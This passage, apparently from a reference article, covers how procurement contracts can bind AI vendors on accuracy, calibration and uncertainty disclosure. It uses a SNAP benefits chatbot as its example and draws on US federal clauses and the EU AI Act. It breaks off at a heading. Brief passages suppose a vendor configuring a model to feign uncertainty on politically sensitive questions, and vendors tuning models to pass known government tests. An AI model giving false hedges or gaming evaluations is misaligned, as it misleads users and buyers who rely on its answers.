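# Procurement contracts as a lever on AI reliability and uncertainty disclosure

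## How a purchase contract works and what reliability means for a language model

A procurement contract is an agreement by which a public body or a firm buys goods or services. It sets out what the seller must deliver, how the buyer may check the delivery, and what happens if the seller falls short. Governments, banks and hospitals now use such contracts to buy language models, which are AI models that are trained on large amounts of text and answer prompts in natural language. Language models sometimes hallucinate, or present a false statement as fact, and no buyer can read every answer before it goes out. But a buyer can specify in the contract how often the system may be wrong, what the seller must disclose about the system's errors, and how the system should respond when it lacks good grounds for an answer.

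### A benefits agency buys a chatbot

Suppose a state agency runs the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP, formerly food stamps), which gives low-income households in the United States money for food. The agency wants a chatbot on its website to answer residents' questions about eligibility, such as whether a cash gift from a relative counts as income or whether a pensioner can deduct the cost of travelling to a doctor.

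This agency is invented, but real ones are similar. According to Anthropic, Maryland plans to deploy a virtual assistant, powered by Anthropic's language model Claude, to help residents apply for SNAP, Medicaid and other benefits. In Los Angeles, the company Nava built a chatbot for the caseworkers who help people apply. *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) reports that Nava's chatbot correctly answered 85% of a set of multiple-choice questions about SNAP. The researchers made the questions hard on purpose, so the chatbot may do better on everyday ones. Still, at that rate, an agency that answered 10,000 questions a month would give 1,500 wrong answers. A resident who is wrongly told that a cash gift does not count may later have to pay benefits back.

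General-purpose models also fall well short on this subject. Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* (2026) tests them on open-ended SNAP questions from every US state and grades each answer against about seven expert-checked criteria. On 12 October 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 5, met 76.93% of the criteria. The score is the share of criteria met, not of questions answered correctly, so an answer can meet six of seven criteria and still miss the one that decides somebody's case.

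### From solicitation to renewal

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), in which the audit office of the US Congress reviewed 13 federal AI purchases, divides a purchase into pre-award, award and post-award phases. The benefits agency could set a requirement about errors at several points in this process, but doing so would get more expensive over time.

A purchase begins with the solicitation, the document that invites vendors to make offers. In it, the agency can state which questions the chatbot must handle, what error rate it will tolerate and which test results each bidder must submit. Vendors are still competing, so a demanding requirement costs the agency less than it will later. Officials of Maven, a US defence programme that uses AI to find potential targets in satellite and aerial imagery, told GAO that their first contracts lacked clear requirements, so they could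 not hold vendors to their weekly deliverables. They are now adding performance requirements before they award follow-on contracts. An agency can also acquire a chatbot without writing any requirements for it. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys on behalf of other federal agencies, bought software for tracking building maintenance in which the vendor had included a chatbot that GSA did not ask for.

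Next the agency evaluates the offers. It can put the same questions to every bidder's chatbot and compare the answers. White House guidance, as summarised by GAO, recommends testing with data that the vendor cannot see and that resemble real use as closely as possible. For the benefits agency, that could mean a few hundred questions from its own call centre, with answers that its policy staff have checked.

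Once a contract is awarded, its terms are fixed, and the agency must negotiate for anything they leave out with a vendor that no longer has a rival. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used an existing contract to buy a planning tool quickly, and its officials told GAO that the contract's terms gave them no way to require testing after award. Such gaps appear to be common in the US states. The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* (2026) analyzes AI contracts in California, Florida and Utah, in which 77% of the provisions were standard boilerplate and 5.3% dealt with transparency. Many governments also buy through cooperative agreements, where one state negotiates a contract and others adopt it as it stands, so they also lack any clause it omitted.

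At acceptance, the agency tests the finished chatbot and decides whether to take it and pay. This check is decisive for a desk or a bridge, but less so for a language model. Agencies mostly buy AI as a continuing service, as GAO found, and the chatbot that answers residents in September may differ from the one accepted in March. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that evidence of reliability holds only for the configuration that produced it, so someone has to retest the affected parts after a change to the model, its instructions or its source documents. The agency therefore needs the right to keep testing during performance and to be told about changes.

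Many contracts run for an initial period and give the agency options to extend. Before extending, the agency regains some of the leverage it had at the start and can ask for new test results or better terms. The Federation of American Scientists proposes that states require a vendor fact sheet both before awarding a contract and before renewing it.

### What the clauses do

The table lists the main contractual devices, with invented terms for the benefits chatbot.

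| Device | What it does | In the chatbot contract |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Describes what the vendor must deliver, precisely enough for both sides to tell whether it has | The chatbot answers questions on SNAP eligibility in this state, using the current policy manual |
| Outcome warranty | Promises that the system will reach a stated result | Fewer than 5% of answers will be wrong |
| Process warranty | Promises that the vendor built and tested the system with stated care, whatever results it gives | The vendor checks every release against the manual before launch |
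| Disclosure duty | Obliges the vendor to reveal errors and limits, or to supply a system that does so in its answers | The vendor reports error rates by topic each quarter |
| Acceptance test | Sets a test that the system must pass before the buyer accepts it and pays | The chatbot answers 500 unseen questions, and the agency's staff grade them |
| Remedy | Settles what the buyer gets if the vendor breaks a promise | The vendor corrects the fault within ten days or refunds a month's fee |
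| Liability cap | Limits what a party must pay under the contract, often to the fees of the last twelve months | The vendor owes at most one year's fees |
| Indemnity | Promises to cover another party's losses, usually from claims by outsiders | The vendor pays if a resident sues the agency over a wrong answer |
| Material requirement | Marks a term as so important that breaking it can justify withholding payment or ending the contract | The agency may terminate if the vendor hides known errors |
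| Flow-down | Obliges the vendor to put the same term into its contracts with subcontractors | The firm that supplies the model must also give notice of changes |

If the vendor ran every check it promised and the chatbot still gets one answer in eight wrong, the vendor has kept the process warranty but broken the outcome warranty. How much the agency can then recover depends on the remedy, the cap, and whether the law lets the vendor disclaim that warranty altogether.

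### Who signs and who can change the model

A developer trains the language model. An integrator builds the model into a product by connecting it to the agency's policy manual, writing its standing instructions and adding filters. A reseller may act as an intermediary, selling access to something it did not make. The vendor is whichever of these firms signs the contract with the agency. The end user is the resident who types the question, and is not a party to the contract.

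Sometimes the developer deals with the buyer directly. Under the Maryland partnership, Anthropic supplies the model and technical support, while a second firm, Percepta, contributes engineers, according to the Maryland Governor's Office. But federal agencies commonly get language models through resellers, integrators and other intermediaries, as the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) notes in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). An agency that gets a model this way depends on the developer's willingness to cooperate, both to learn about the product and to have it altered.

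Flow-down clauses are the usual answer to this problem, and GSA has drafted a set for language models. According to the law firm Jenner & Block, the March 2026 draft made the contractor responsible for every AI provider in the chain, even one that was not its subcontractor. The June draft, on which GSA took comments until August, instead defines four roles. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) lists them as the developer, the system operator that hosts the model, the system integrator that adapts it, and the service provider that delivers the finished application. Each role has its own flow-down clause, and the prime contractor, the firm that signs with the government, must pass the right terms on to each supplier (Holland & Knight, 2026).

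Sellers object that they cannot always do this. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, which represents firms that sell to the federal government, says in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) that most contractors integrate or merely use someone else's model. It says they lack the technical access to change the model and the bargaining power to make the developer comply, and that the developer's standard terms may rule out the obligation the contractor is supposed to pass on. It asked GSA to excuse a contractor whenever a developer's refusal causes the breach. The association has an interest in making this argument, but OMB, on the buyers' side, describes the same dependence.

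The objection applies to only part of the system, though. An integrator cannot retrain the model, but it chooses the documents the model consults and decides whether the chatbot asks follow-up questions. When Vals AI gave models a single SNAP question and no tools, they met 28.2% of the criteria on average, compared with 58.4% when they could search the web and ask the resident for details. If the benefits chatbot quotes last year's income limit because nobody replaced the manual, the vendor can correct the error. If the model invents a limit that appears in no manual, the vendor can add a check that catches some of the inventions, but the developer would have to fix the underlying tendency.

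### Accuracy, reliability, calibration and abstention

One question from the Vals AI test helps distinguish these properties. A person in Missouri who no longer qualifies for SNAP asks how long the remaining benefits will stay on the payment card. According to the experts' notes, Missouri removes each deposit 274 days after issuing it, whether or not the person uses the card. Federal rules also let a state count from the last use of the card, so a model can easily give the wrong rule. A resident who believed that answer might make small purchases to keep an old balance from expiring, and lose the money anyway.

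*Accuracy* is the share of questions the chatbot answers correctly. It answers this one correctly if it gives the 274-day rule as Missouri applies it.

*Reliability* is how consistently a system gives correct results on the buyer's tasks, across repeated tries, rewordings and time. If the resident asks about "SNAP benefits" on Monday and a neighbour asks about "food stamp money" on Thursday, both need the right rule. A model can score high on accuracy and still be unreliable. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on simple tasks, each in four closely related versions. The best five models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when a model had to answer all four versions correctly four times each. The gap might be smaller for a benefits chatbot, because the researchers had picked tasks that at least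 one model had already failed, and most of the wrong answers involved reading images.

A contract that asks only for "consistent" answers may get useless ones. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measure consistency by whether a system has the same outcome each time it attempts a task, so a system that always fails scores as well as one that always succeeds. They treat consistency as one component of reliability, along with robustness to rewording and faults, predictability of failure, and limits on the harm a failure causes. Across 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, they found that consistency had improved little while calibration had improved noticeably.

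*Calibration* is agreement between stated confidence and actual accuracy. If the chatbot attaches "80% sure" to its Missouri answer, nobody can tell from that one answer whether the figure is right. The agency would have to collect all the answers marked 80% and check whether about 80 in every 100 were correct. Even well-calibrated figures might not help a resident much. A chatbot that is right four times in five and says "80% sure" under every answer is perfectly calibrated, but the resident can't tell which answers to double-check. Rabanser and colleagues therefore also measure *discrimination*, the ability to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones, and found that the recent models had not improved at it on both of their tests.

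A model *abstains* when it declines to answer because it lacks sufficient grounds. In the sample conversation that Vals AI published, the model had searched Missouri's public pages without finding the rule. When asked which method the state uses, it replied, "I could not confirm it, and I'm not going to guess." It advised the resident to plan on the stricter method and gave a number to call. A grader who gives credit only for the correct rule would mark this reply down. Pan and colleagues would count it as a success, because they consider a system reliable when it recognises a gap in its grounds and either abstains or passes the matter to a human. The agency and the vendor can each hold one of these views in good faith, and if the contract doesn't specify how to score abstention, they will discover the disagreement at the acceptance test. Because a chatbot that declined every question would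 never give a wrong answer, they also need some limit on abstention.

### Telling the user and telling the buyer

The Missouri reply is an example of answer-level disclosure, which is a statement of uncertainty in the model's answer to the user. In document-level disclosure, the vendor tells the buyer about the model's error rates, limits and failure modes. For the benefits chatbot, the vendor might report that 12% of answers in testing were wrong, and that most of the mistakes concerned overpayments and households with changing incomes.

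Residents and the agency can respond to errors in different ways, so they need different information. A resident who reads that the chatbot could not confirm a rule can call the office before spending or losing money. An error rate of 12% doesn't help that resident, because it doesn't show whether this particular answer is wrong. The agency learns almost nothing from one hedged reply, but it can use the error rate to choose between vendors, negotiate the price, or send every question about overpayments to its staff.

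A vendor can also fulfil one duty without fulfilling the other. It could report the 12% truthfully while every wrong answer sounded as sure as the right ones. Another vendor could supply a chatbot that ends each reply with "please check with your local office", which discloses some uncertainty, but the agency would still have no idea how often the chatbot errs.

Gosciak and colleagues asked 125 caseworkers to answer SNAP questions and showed most of them chatbot suggestions that had been made right or wrong on purpose. On easy questions, which caseworkers mostly got right unaided, a wrong suggestion cut their accuracy by two thirds. Residents without caseworkers' training can hardly be expected to do better. A warning attached to the doubtful answers might have helped. But caseworkers also passed over good advice. On hard questions, even those who saw only correct suggestions scored just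 65%. The experiment did not vary how sure the suggestions sounded, so the effect of warnings is a guess, but a warning on every answer would probably lead people to ignore still more of the good ones.

A buyer can easily ask for a model that discloses uncertainty in its answers, then check the vendor's disclosures about the product instead. The executive order behind the OMB memorandum says that language models shall "acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory". The memorandum requires agencies to request from vendors at least an acceptable use policy, a summary "card" on the model, system or data, user guides and a channel for complaints. An agency could receive all of these and still not know what its chatbot will tell the resident in Missouri.

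## The duty to acknowledge uncertainty in United States federal contracts

President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", on 23 July 2025. The order instructs federal agencies, so it reaches AI companies through their government contracts. It sets two "Unbiased AI Principles" for the language models that the government buys. Ideological neutrality requires models to be nonpartisan tools. Truth-seeking requires them to answer factual questions truthfully, to prioritize "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity", and to "acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory".

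Officials have since added that last phrase, with changes, to White House guidance and the contract clauses of two agencies. Its condition is narrower than it looks, because it concerns what reliable information exists, whether or not the model has found it. Missouri's rule on when SNAP benefits expire, for instance, is definite. A model that fails to find the rule and guesses has good reason to be uncertain, but the reliable information is neither incomplete nor contradictory. Read literally, the duty to acknowledge uncertainty does not cover that guess, though the duty to be truthful does. Many hallucinations are of this kind, where a correct answer exists and the model makes up a different one.

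### What agencies must request from vendors

The order required the Office of Management and Budget to write guidance, which OMB issued as memorandum M-26-04 on 11 December 2025. The memorandum covers executive and military departments, independent agencies and wholly owned government corporations. It applies to any language model they procure, however they deploy or modify it. Since that date, every solicitation or order for a language model has had to include requirements on the two principles. Where practicable, agencies should also amend each existing contract, at the latest before extending it. They had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures and give staff a way to report outputs that violate the principles.

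OMB's memorandum exempts national security systems, though OMB encourages agencies to follow the rules there too. It also exempts models that an agency gets under a free, open-source licence, although the agency should still check them before use. The memorandum doesn't cover AI that a contractor happens to use for its own administration. Nor does it cover an agency's rules for private users of AI, investigations of AI products, or work on general testing standards. An agency that builds its own language model, or buys a different type of AI model, has to decide whether to apply the requirements.

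The memorandum expires on 11 December 2027 unless OMB's director decides otherwise. Its expiry would not remove clauses from contracts already signed, and the order would stand until a president revoked it.

OMB told agencies to write their own requirements, without supplying a template clause, and to get enough information from the vendor to judge whether the model complies. Agencies are to request at least the acceptable use policy, the summary card, the user guides and a channel for complaints, which can be a general inbox. The card typically covers the model's training, known risks and scores on standard tests.

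A vendor that already publishes a card and a help page could supply most of this without running new tests. An agency may decide that its planned use requires more, which OMB notes could be the case for public-facing models. Three of the optional requests directly concern uncertainty.

One is for system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's question. OMB singles out instructions on what the model should do when reliable information is "incomplete, contradictory, or subject to individual interpretation". In the benefits chatbot, such an instruction might tell the model to give the county office's number whenever the policy manual doesn't settle a question. The agency can read the instruction in a minute, and it is useful to know before award if the vendor hasn't written one. But models do not always follow their instructions.

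An agency can also request benchmark scores that compare how a model handles ambiguous and straightforward questions. Suppose the benefits chatbot answered 90% of the straightforward questions correctly and 55% of the ambiguous ones. The agency would learn where its staff need to step in, but not whether the chatbot expressed doubt about the 45% it got wrong. OMB's wording allows scores for "bias, helpfulness, honesty, or accuracy", and because of the "or", a vendor could submit a helpfulness score without an honesty score.

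The remaining request is for product features that make a model cite its sources. These help with the Missouri problem, which the order's phrase doesn't cover. A resident who gets the wrong rule with a link to a federal page can see that the page isn't Missouri's, but only if they open the link.

OMB advises agencies not to demand sensitive technical data such as model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. An agency may use the disclosures to compare bids if it states this in the solicitation, which gives vendors a commercial reason to answer the optional questions well.

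### The Energy Department turns the duty into paperwork

The Department of Energy's *Acquisition Letter 2026-05* (2026) puts the memorandum into practice. The letter, dated 8 May, is addressed to the department's contracting officers and has an attached clause, dated April, that vendors must accept. The two documents define truth-seeking differently.

The letter's definition stays close to the order's and includes "acknowledging uncertainty where information is incomplete or contradictory". The department dropped the order's word "reliable" before "information", which widens the condition because unreliable sources often contradict each other. The clause instead defines truth-seeking to mean that the system "is oriented toward generating factual, grounded, and accurate outputs with documented limitations", and omits the duty to acknowledge uncertainty. A vendor is bound by the clause it signs,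 and could fairly object if the department later held it to the definition in the letter.

Another paragraph of the clause requires the contractor to document known limitations and failure modes, "including domains in which outputs are less reliable", and to give end users clear guidance and warnings about them. Suppose the department buys an assistant that answers homeowners' questions about energy rebates, and the vendor's user guide warns that its answers about state programmes are less reliable. A homeowner in Ohio asks about a state rebate, and the assistant confidently quotes an amount from a programme that closed last year. The vendor has disclosed the limitation, but the homeowner would see the warning only by reading the guide.

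Another sentence in the clause might still apply to the answer itself. It bars the contractor from designing or configuring the system in a way that "obscures or misrepresents the limits of the system's reliability or authority". The department could argue that an assistant misrepresents its reliability if it states guesses and facts in the same tone. The vendor would reply that the sentence seems to be about systems that pose as official decision-makers, since it appears under the heading "Human accountability", next to a statement that AI outputs are only advisory. Both arguments are reasonable, so a buyer shouldn't rely on this sentence to replace the missing phrase.

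The change did make compliance easier for the department to check. A contracting officer can confirm in an afternoon that a list of limitations exists, but checking whether a model acknowledges uncertainty requires a set of questions on which the evidence is thin or divided, and people to grade the answers. A list of weak domains also helps the department decide which questions not to give the assistant. The duty covers only "known" limitations, which could reward a vendor for not looking for others, but the clause also requires the contractor to re-verify its compliance every year and keep records of accuracy and reliability tests in the areas the government cares about. The department also added a warranty about how the vendor built the system and told its officers to set minimum accuracy thresholds in their solicitations.

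The clause also does not apply to the department's management and operating contracts, under which outside organisations run its national laboratories. The department said that guidance for those contracts would follow.

### Three versions from the General Services Administration

GSA's clause matters more widely because other agencies buy through GSA's contracts. GSA published drafts in March and June 2026, and the final version took effect on 19 October. The clause is mostly about protecting government data, but each version includes a passage on truthfulness, and GSA changed its strength each time.

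GSA's March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), applied to contracts for any AI capabilities. The contractor had to "make commercial efforts to ensure" that the system followed the two principles. Under the first, the system "must be truthful" and "must acknowledge uncertainty", with the same condition as in the order. GSA did not define "commercial efforts", an unusual phrase in contracts, where the usual term is "commercially reasonable efforts". The draft also dealt with uncertainty indirectly. A system that retrieved documents had to give full source attribution, with direct links and relevant excerpts. On request, the contractor had to hand over existing documents on the system's limitations, "truthfulness concerns" and performance.

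In June GSA narrowed the clause to language models that process government data and opened it to public comment through *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026). The revised clause exempted models embedded in common commercial products, such as word processors, and models incidental to the purchase. But it made the truthfulness duty stricter by requiring the contractor to "ensure" that the model's development and monitoring followed the principles. Jenner & Block pointed out that it also dropped the "commercial efforts" qualifier.

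Industry objected, and GSA conceded several points. GSA received more than 75 comments over the summer, according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026). It then issued the clause as a class deviation, a departure from its own regulations that serves as policy until the agency withdraws it or makes it permanent through formal rulemaking. Contracting officers could use the clause immediately and add it to existing contracts.

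The final clause applies when the government buys a language model, a chatbot, an AI agent or a similar product in which the model is a material feature, and government data goes into or comes out of it. According to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), the clause does not apply to a contractor's purely internal systems. GSA deleted the June draft's definitions of the four supplier roles. The contractor must instead pass the clause down to subcontractors that design, develop, deploy, operate or monitor a model processing government data as part of the product.

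The table compares the successive wordings.

| Text | Who owes the duty | How strict it is | What it requires on uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order, July 2025 | The model | "shall" | Acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory |
| OMB memorandum, December 2025 | The agency | "must" | Put requirements on the principles into contracts and collect documents |
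| GSA draft, March 2026 | The contractor, for the system | "commercial efforts to ensure" | As in the order |
| Energy Department clause, April 2026 | The contractor | "will design, configure, operate, and maintain" | Accurate outputs "with documented limitations" |
| GSA draft, June 2026 | The contractor, for the model | "must ensure" | As in the order |
| GSA final clause, October 2026 | The contractor, and perhaps the model | "reasonable efforts", perhaps not for uncertainty | As in the order |

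### Who must acknowledge uncertainty under the final clause

Will quotes the October sentence in full. It requires the contractor to "use reasonable efforts to design, train, and configure the LLM" so that the model will respond to factual prompts and "prioritize accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity". The sentence then adds "and must acknowledge uncertainty", followed by the familiar condition.

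GSA made two small cuts. It shortened "historical accuracy" to "accuracy", which suits a benefits chatbot better. It also removed the requirement that the model be truthful. The June draft required the model to "be truthful in responding to" factual questions, but now it has to "respond to" them. The instruction to prioritise accuracy partly covers this, but a system can prioritise accuracy and still be wrong.

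The end of the sentence is harder to interpret. Grammatically, the contractor is the only possible subject of the second "must". If GSA had wanted the model to acknowledge uncertainty as part of the contractor's reasonable efforts, it could have listed "respond", "prioritize" and "acknowledge" together. The extra "must" takes acknowledgement out of that list and makes it unconditional. But the contractor doesn't answer residents' questions itself, so it is unclear what it would have to do, unless it is to admit the model's weaknesses to the agency in writing.

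The drafting history suggests that GSA meant the model. In both earlier drafts, the phrase completed a sentence about what the system or the model "must prioritize". GSA seems to have rewritten the start of the sentence and kept the end.

The history is less helpful on strictness. In March, GSA placed every "must" under the general duty to make commercial efforts, so it has used the word before without meaning an absolute guarantee. In August, however, the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement asked for "commercially reasonable efforts" on truthfulness, historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, in a proposed sentence that did not mention uncertainty. GSA may have softened the part that the sellers complained about and deliberately left the rest strict.

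There are therefore three possible readings, and they give different results. Suppose that a federal agency bought the benefits chatbot under this clause and the chatbot gave three bad answers:

- *A settled fact.* A resident of Missouri asks how long benefits stay on the card. The chatbot confidently says that the period runs from the last use of the card.
- *A disputed statistic.* A journalist asks what share of eligible households do not claim SNAP. Two sound surveys put it at 12% and 19% (invented figures). The chatbot says 12% and doesn't mention the other survey.
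- *A question with no reliable source.* A county official asks how many residents wrongly believe that a gift from a relative disqualifies them. Nobody has measured this. The chatbot says "about 30%".

| Bad answer | If reasonable efforts cover the whole sentence | If the model must always acknowledge uncertainty | If the contractor must acknowledge uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settled fact | Breach only if the vendor made too little effort on accuracy | The same | The same |
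| Disputed statistic | Breach only if the vendor made too little effort, for example by never testing the chatbot on conflicting sources | Breach | No breach if the vendor told the agency that the chatbot may overlook conflicting figures |
| No reliable source | Breach only if the vendor made too little effort to prevent invented figures | Breach | No breach if the vendor told the agency that the chatbot may invent figures |

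The duty to acknowledge uncertainty does not apply to the Missouri answer under any reading, because reliable information exists. That answer may also harm a resident the most.

For the disputed statistic, "reasonable efforts" has a fairly clear meaning. The vendor could instruct the chatbot to report both figures when sources differ, then test it on pairs of documents that disagree. A vendor that did neither would struggle to call its efforts reasonable. The question without a source is harder. When two surveys conflict, the documents the chatbot retrieves show the disagreement. To recognise that nobody has measured something, the chatbot has to search, find nothing, and treat the lack of results as evidence. Even if the vendor took every sensible step, the chatbot might still occasionally invent a figure.

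A vendor would constantly breach a duty that allowed the model no exceptions. If 200 of the agency's 10,000 monthly questions involved missing or conflicting evidence, and the chatbot acknowledged this in 95% of them, ten answers a month would still breach the contract. No agency would end a contract over ten answers, but it could always cite a breach if it wanted to end the contract for another reason. Vendors could protect themselves by having the chatbot add "sources may be incomplete" to every answer. Only the general call for accuracy in the sentence discourages that.

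The grammar best supports reading the sentence to mean that the contractor itself must acknowledge uncertainty, which would bring GSA's clause close to the Energy Department's. However, this reading fits the purpose worst, since the rest of the sentence is about how a model answers users. Reading the whole sentence as a duty to make reasonable efforts seems the most workable, but the text doesn't settle the matter. A vendor would be wise to plan for the strict reading, and an agency would be wise to assume the lenient one.

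An agency can avoid the problem by adding a sentence to the contract. The sentence might require the contractor to use reasonable efforts to configure the chatbot to tell the user when sources conflict, when they do not settle the question, and when the chatbot has not found an answer. The third condition would also cover the Missouri case.

### Who decides what counts as reliable

Neither the order nor OMB's memorandum defines "reliable", "incomplete" or "contradictory". The Association for Competitive Technology (2026), which represents small and medium-sized software firms, told GSA that a contractor could interpret the principles reasonably, spend heavily to follow them, and still lose the contract because the government interpreted them differently. Interpretations might also vary between agencies or change with a new administration. The Energy Department's clause differs from GSA's,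 which suggests that the worry about variation between agencies is justified.

The association also objected that the June draft let the government test a model against the principles without disclosing its methods until it moved to terminate the contract. The association accepted that vendors shouldn't see the exact questions, since they might build models to pass them, but it asked for a general description of what the government would measure, fixed when the contract is signed. Providing one would take the government little effort. Will reports that under the final clause, the government may still assess models for bias, truthfulness and "other factors determined by the Government".

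Vague standards also leave room for political use. The association cited the Department of War's dispute with Anthropic as a sign that arbitrary decisions are "not just theoretical". It filed a court brief on Anthropic's side, so it is not a neutral observer. But the uncertainty phrase itself is clearly open to such use. An official who dislikes a well-supported finding could call the evidence contradictory and demand that the model express doubt. Another could insist that a weak but convenient study is reliable and object when the model hedges.

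The phrase offers some protection against this because only conflicts between reliable sources count. An official can't create uncertainty just by pointing to a website that disagrees. The duty to prioritise scientific inquiry should also lead a model to follow the weight of evidence. These protections only work if somebody other than the official judges which sources are reliable. That is simple for the benefits chatbot, because the agency can name the state policy manual and the federal regulations as the reliable sources, but no such list is possible for an assistant that answers questions on any subject.

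### Whether a model can know when to hedge

The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement argued that no available language model can guarantee truthful answers, because hallucination is an inherent limitation of the technology. An absolute duty would therefore make contractors liable for false answers they could not prevent. BSA, a software industry group, likewise said the principles were infeasible as GSA had drafted them.

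This is a good argument against "must be truthful", and GSA has removed those words. It has less force against the duty to acknowledge uncertainty, because a model doesn't need to have the right answer to detect that the evidence is thin or divided. Still, it could fail at that too, and it would then express doubt in the wrong places. The research on this is mixed. In tests by Rabanser and colleagues, recent models had improved at calibration but not consistently at discrimination. The model in the Missouri conversation did detect the gap, but one conversation can't show how often that happens.

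How well a model can do this also depends on the product around it. A chatbot that searches the policy manual can report that two passages conflict or that no passage covers the question, while one that answers from memory has no documents to compare. An integrator can build that kind of search even though it can't retrain the model. The final clause refers to efforts to "design, train, and configure" but does not specify which supplier must do what.

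These technical limits are a reason to require vendors to try to make their chatbots express doubt, rather than to guarantee that they will. The limits don't excuse a vendor that hasn't tried, so they aren't a reason to drop the duty.

### Why truth-seeking and neutrality come together

The order groups truth-seeking and ideological neutrality under a single name, and OMB requires contracts to address both. Under the June draft, a contractor that failed to correct a breach of either principle could lose the contract and have to pay part of the cost of removing the model.

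Defenders of the rules treat inaccuracy and ideological bias as parts of the same problem. OMB describes the order's aim as reliable outputs "free from harmful ideological biases or social agendas", and presents both principles as a way to increase public trust. They reason that a model tuned to favour a political cause will eventually misstate facts that hurt the cause, so a rule on accuracy that ignored ideology would miss an important source of error. The order still permits ideological judgments that the user has prompted or can readily see, so the neutrality principle is partly a disclosure rule.

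Critics reply that the government wrote its own politics into the test. The March draft forbade models to favour "ideological dogmas such as Diversity, Equity, Inclusion", and gave no example from the other side. It also left out the order's exception for judgments that the user can see. GSA removed the reference to diversity in June, as Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026) notes, but kept the rest. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement called the terms "neutral, nonpartisan" and "ideological dogmas" subjective and untestable. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that had major issues with the June draft, and that the principles were one of the points in dispute.

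GSA's June draft forbade developers from introducing ideological judgments through "training data selection," among other means, but it would have allowed selection for other reasons. The Association for Competitive Technology therefore went too far when it argued that almost every model would violate the wording because every developer has to select data. Its stronger objection was that a firm building on someone else's published model can't audit the choices behind it.

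The two principles can also conflict, most likely over the duty to acknowledge uncertainty. Suppose the evidence on a question is strong but one party dislikes the answer. Truth-seeking requires the model to state the answer plainly. A nervous vendor might instead have the model say that views differ, because nobody will accuse that answer of partisanship. The user would then get a false statement of uncertainty, even though the rule was meant to produce honest ones.

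The documents show signs of this confusion. In its request for system prompts, OMB listed incomplete and contradictory information alongside matters of "individual interpretation". But a model should state what nobody knows when there is a gap in the data, and set out the competing views when people disagree about values. The Energy Department went further in confusing the two. OMB had suggested comparing ambiguous and straightforward questions to measure several qualities, including honesty and accuracy, but the department's clause uses the same comparison to test only "ideological neutrality".

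Whether the principles belong together depends largely on whether the government can recognise a distorted answer without relying on the political views of whoever is in office. It often can when the question has a checkable answer, such as an income limit or a filing date. This is much harder for contested social questions, where most of the objections to the neutrality wording apply.

GSA's final clause mostly drops the term "unbiased AI principles," along with the ban on embedding partisan judgments, but keeps the sentence about accuracy and uncertainty. Will (2026) reports in *'Hallelujah'* that some commenters were relieved but still worried about how the clause would work in practice. OMB's memorandum still requires contracts to address both principles, so an agency that relies on GSA's wording may have to add its own neutrality term.

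OMB accepts that the principles can matter to different degrees. For example, it expects truth-seeking to be more relevant than neutrality for a tool that summarises cybersecurity incidents. The same is largely true of a chatbot that explains SNAP deductions. The state agency that buys the chatbot is not subject to the memorandum, and can require it to indicate when it has not found the rule without setting any terms on ideology.

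## The supplier's duty to state accuracy and limits in European and other public contracts

The European Union's rules begin with what the supplier must write down, rather than with how a model should answer, as the White House rules do. The EU's 2024 AI Act requires a firm that sells a high-risk AI system to declare how accurate the system is and what could make it less accurate. Public buyers can copy this duty into their contracts, which lets them enforce it themselves and add to it.

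### Accuracy and limits under the AI Act

The Act places most duties on the provider, the firm that puts an AI system on the market under its own name. The organisation that uses the system is the deployer. As adopted in 2024, Article 13 requires the provider of a high-risk system to supply instructions for use. These must state the accuracy that the provider has tested and the deployer can expect, the metrics used to measure it, and any known and foreseeable circumstances that could affect it. Article 15 requires the system to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness (the ability to cope with errors, faults and inconsistencies) and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout its life.

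Neither article sets a minimum accuracy. A provider that truthfully declares 70% accuracy has fulfilled the duty to declare, and a regulator who objected would have to argue that 70% is not appropriate for the system's purpose. The instructions are written for the deployer, although providers of many high-risk systems must also file them in a public EU database. A provider might make a chatbot express doubt to help the deployer interpret its answers, but the articles do not specifically require this.

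These duties do not apply yet. For most high-risk uses they were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. Articles 13 and 15 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, education and public benefits. For AI in products with their own EU safety rules, such as toys and medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028.

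For systems that reach the market before those dates, the Act applies only if their design later changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. An agency that bought a high-risk system in June 2027 might therefore wait three years for a declaration of accuracy, unless its contract required one sooner.

The benefits chatbot could count as high-risk in Europe, depending on what it does. Annex III covers AI that public authorities use to evaluate people's eligibility for essential benefits. A chatbot that explains how the rules treat a cash gift probably falls outside this category, but one that uses a household's income and rent to tell the household whether it qualifies comes much closer to being covered. The European Commission published draft guidelines on classification at about the same time as the July amendments,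 according to the law firm Paul, Weiss in *Next stop on the digital omnibus*. A buyer can ask for the same information by contract whether or not the chatbot is classified as high-risk.

### What the model clauses add

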